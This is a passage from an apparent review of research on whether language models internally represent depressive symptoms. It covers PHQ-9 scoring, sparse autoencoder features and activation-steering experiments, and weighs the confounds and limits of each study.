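Gemma 2 9B, a smaller and older model than Zhu and colleagues used, was given each person's written answer as if the model had written it, and then chose among the four PHQ-9 options, labelled A to D. Its scores correlated with people's own scores at 0.56 to 0.78 for single items and 0.87 for the total. This was a Mirror evaluation, since the open questions came from the questionnaire, so the 0.87 is stronger evidence of reliability than of validity. The model scored people who had answered "not at all" about one point too high on average,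 and it scored those with severe symptoms too low.

Onysk and Huys looked for the symptoms inside the model by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to encode each activation as a few features from a large set and to reconstruct the activation from them. They also trained it to predict each person's PHQ-9 answers from the features. For people not in the training data, its predictions correlated with the actual item scores at about 0.6 or higher.

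They then changed the model's activations in four steps:

1. For each PHQ-9 item, they calculated the smallest change in the features that would raise or lower the autoencoder's predicted score by a set amount.
2. They converted the changed features back into an activation.
3. They moved the model's own activation towards or away from this new one, at the last token before it chose a letter.
4. They compared the model's answers with and without the change.

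Most answers moved in the intended direction, towards more or less severe, although the participant's text stayed the same. This is stronger evidence than separation, because an internal by-product with no influence on the score could not have moved the answers.

The experiment does not show what the altered activation represents. The change came just before the model picked a letter, so it might have made the model favour D without affecting anything related to symptoms. Reversing the letters, as Lin did with other models, would test this. If the same change still made the answers more severe when A meant "nearly every day", a bias towards D could not explain the effect.

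It is also unclear whether the change for one item affected only that item. A change meant to worsen sleep might also have worsened appetite and guilt, which would mean it was acting on overall severity. Onysk and Huys write that the specificity of what they identified needs further work.

A second experiment, with 553 other people, provides some evidence that the features apply to more than questionnaire answers. Participants heard either cheerful or gloomy diary entries and wrote a continuation. The autoencoder's score for low mood was higher for continuations of the gloomy entries, and it predicted how much the writers' own mood had shifted. But the diaries were extreme examples of high and low mood, so they were easy to tell apart.

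### When steering shows less than it seems to

Changing a model's activations can improve its answers even when the change isn't based on a symptom. In *Navigating through the hidden embedding space*, Ravenda, Raballo and colleagues (2025) used a small model to judge whether Reddit posts were relevant to each BDI-II item. They showed the model each post twice, once followed by the right answer and once by the wrong one, and took the difference between the average activations as a steering vector. Adding the vector made the model's judgements more accurate and improved its estimates of how 80 Reddit users had filled in the BDI-II.

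Of the 21,580 posts in their dataset, 19,109 were irrelevant, so the right answer was usually 0. If the training examples had the same balance, the vector would mainly have pushed the model towards answering 0. Ravenda and colleagues suspected that small models over-detect symptoms, and such a vector would correct that even if it carried no information about sadness or sleep.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claims, in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*. They studied twelve open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, using a sparse autoencoder trained on sentences labelled with symptoms of depression or mania. Each feature became stronger as the symptom in the text became more intense, and steering a feature made the model's writing reflect that symptom.

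Lee and colleagues also tested whether one symptom brings on others. A model answered the same 30 questions about symptoms in each of 50 rounds, and for each answer it could see only its previous answers to the other 29. For the first 25 rounds, they steered one feature, such as guilt. Other depressive features became more active, while manic features mostly did not, and many of these effects persisted after the steering stopped. The spread was stronger in larger models.

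This method finds links between symptoms more directly than analysing a model's scores does, because the researchers caused the first symptom themselves. But Lee and colleagues kept only symptoms they considered applicable to an AI system, so they left out sleep, appetite and fatigue, whose links to other symptoms clinicians would most want to check.

The persistence also has a simpler explanation, since a model given 29 gloomy answers will tend to write a matching thirtieth. Lee and colleagues think this cannot explain everything. When they told the larger models to respond normally, the instruction had less effect when several features were active together than when only one was. They would expect the opposite from a model that was only keeping its text consistent. That expectation is debatable, since several related signs of gloom could easily be harder to override than one. Lee and colleagues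 accept that the models are partly matching patterns in their training text, and do not claim that the models feel distress.

### Depression or distress in general?

Gemma 2 estimated GAD-7 scores from the same answers about depression, and its estimates correlated with people's real anxiety scores at 0.75. The model may be tracking general distress, but the correlation could also arise because depressed people are often anxious, and someone who writes about restlessness or poor concentration may well mention worry.

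By a rough calculation, a score that measured only depression and correlated at 0.87 with the PHQ-9 would reach 0.75 with the GAD-7 only if the two questionnaires correlated at about 0.86 (0.75 ÷ 0.87). If they correlated less strongly in this sample, the model probably captured some information specific to anxiety. A better check is whether the model's anxiety scores predict the GAD-7 more accurately than its depression scores do. In Gu and colleagues' data, models' scores for depression and worry were almost interchangeable.

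Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, represented depressive language, positive or negative sentiment, and political leaning as sets of 20 directions in the activations of five open models. They measured how much two sets overlap on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Depression and sentiment overlapped by 0.22 to 0.33, depending on the model, and depression and politics by 0.04 to 0.18. The models therefore represent depressive language as related to negative sentiment but distinct from it.

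Comparing depression with anxiety, grief or physical illness would be a stronger test than comparing it with general sentiment, but the result may depend on how researchers construct the directions. Barenholtz describes a 2026 study of pain in which the overlap between pain and fear was only 0.12 when the researchers compared pain with unpleasant but painless situations, including fear, and 0.58 when they compared it with neutral sentences. Static word vectors showed the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues compared depression only with cheerful text, so their vector probably contains a lot of general unhappiness.

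### From internal evidence to understanding

Evidence from inside a model can help test the claim that a model could match the rating criteria only by understanding the symptoms. Finding that its internal representations separate the symptoms does little to support this claim, because averaged word vectors can separate many of them too. Changing a representation and seeing the model's answers change is stronger evidence, but it does not establish understanding. For example, a model that scored depression by counting gloomy words would have to store the count somewhere, and raising that count would make its answers more severe. The count would cause the score even though the model did not understand depression.

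Researchers need to know what activates a feature as well as how it affects the model's scores. They could record a candidate sleep feature while the model reads paired cases, such as the insomniac and the parent of a newborn, and then raise the feature's activation. The feature should be active only for the insomniac, and raising it should change the sleep score a lot and the guilt score hardly at all. None of the studies above has reported a symptom representation that passes both tests.

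Beckmann and Queloz point out that a model can have a sound method and still use shortcuts, so a feature that passed might play only a small part in the model's usual answers. Strengthening a feature shows that it can influence the answer, but removing it and measuring the loss in accuracy would show how much the model depends on it.

Such experiments require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have only for open models. All the findings on depressive symptoms in this section come from models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen, while many of the best results on rating depression came from GPT and Claude models. There is some evidence that larger commercial models have comparable representations of emotion. Barenholtz cites a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, which found activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that predict what a character in a story is feeling and influence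 the model's behaviour. But an emotion such as sadness differs from a clinical symptom, which has a duration and a degree of impairment, and the study did not test whether the model represents these.
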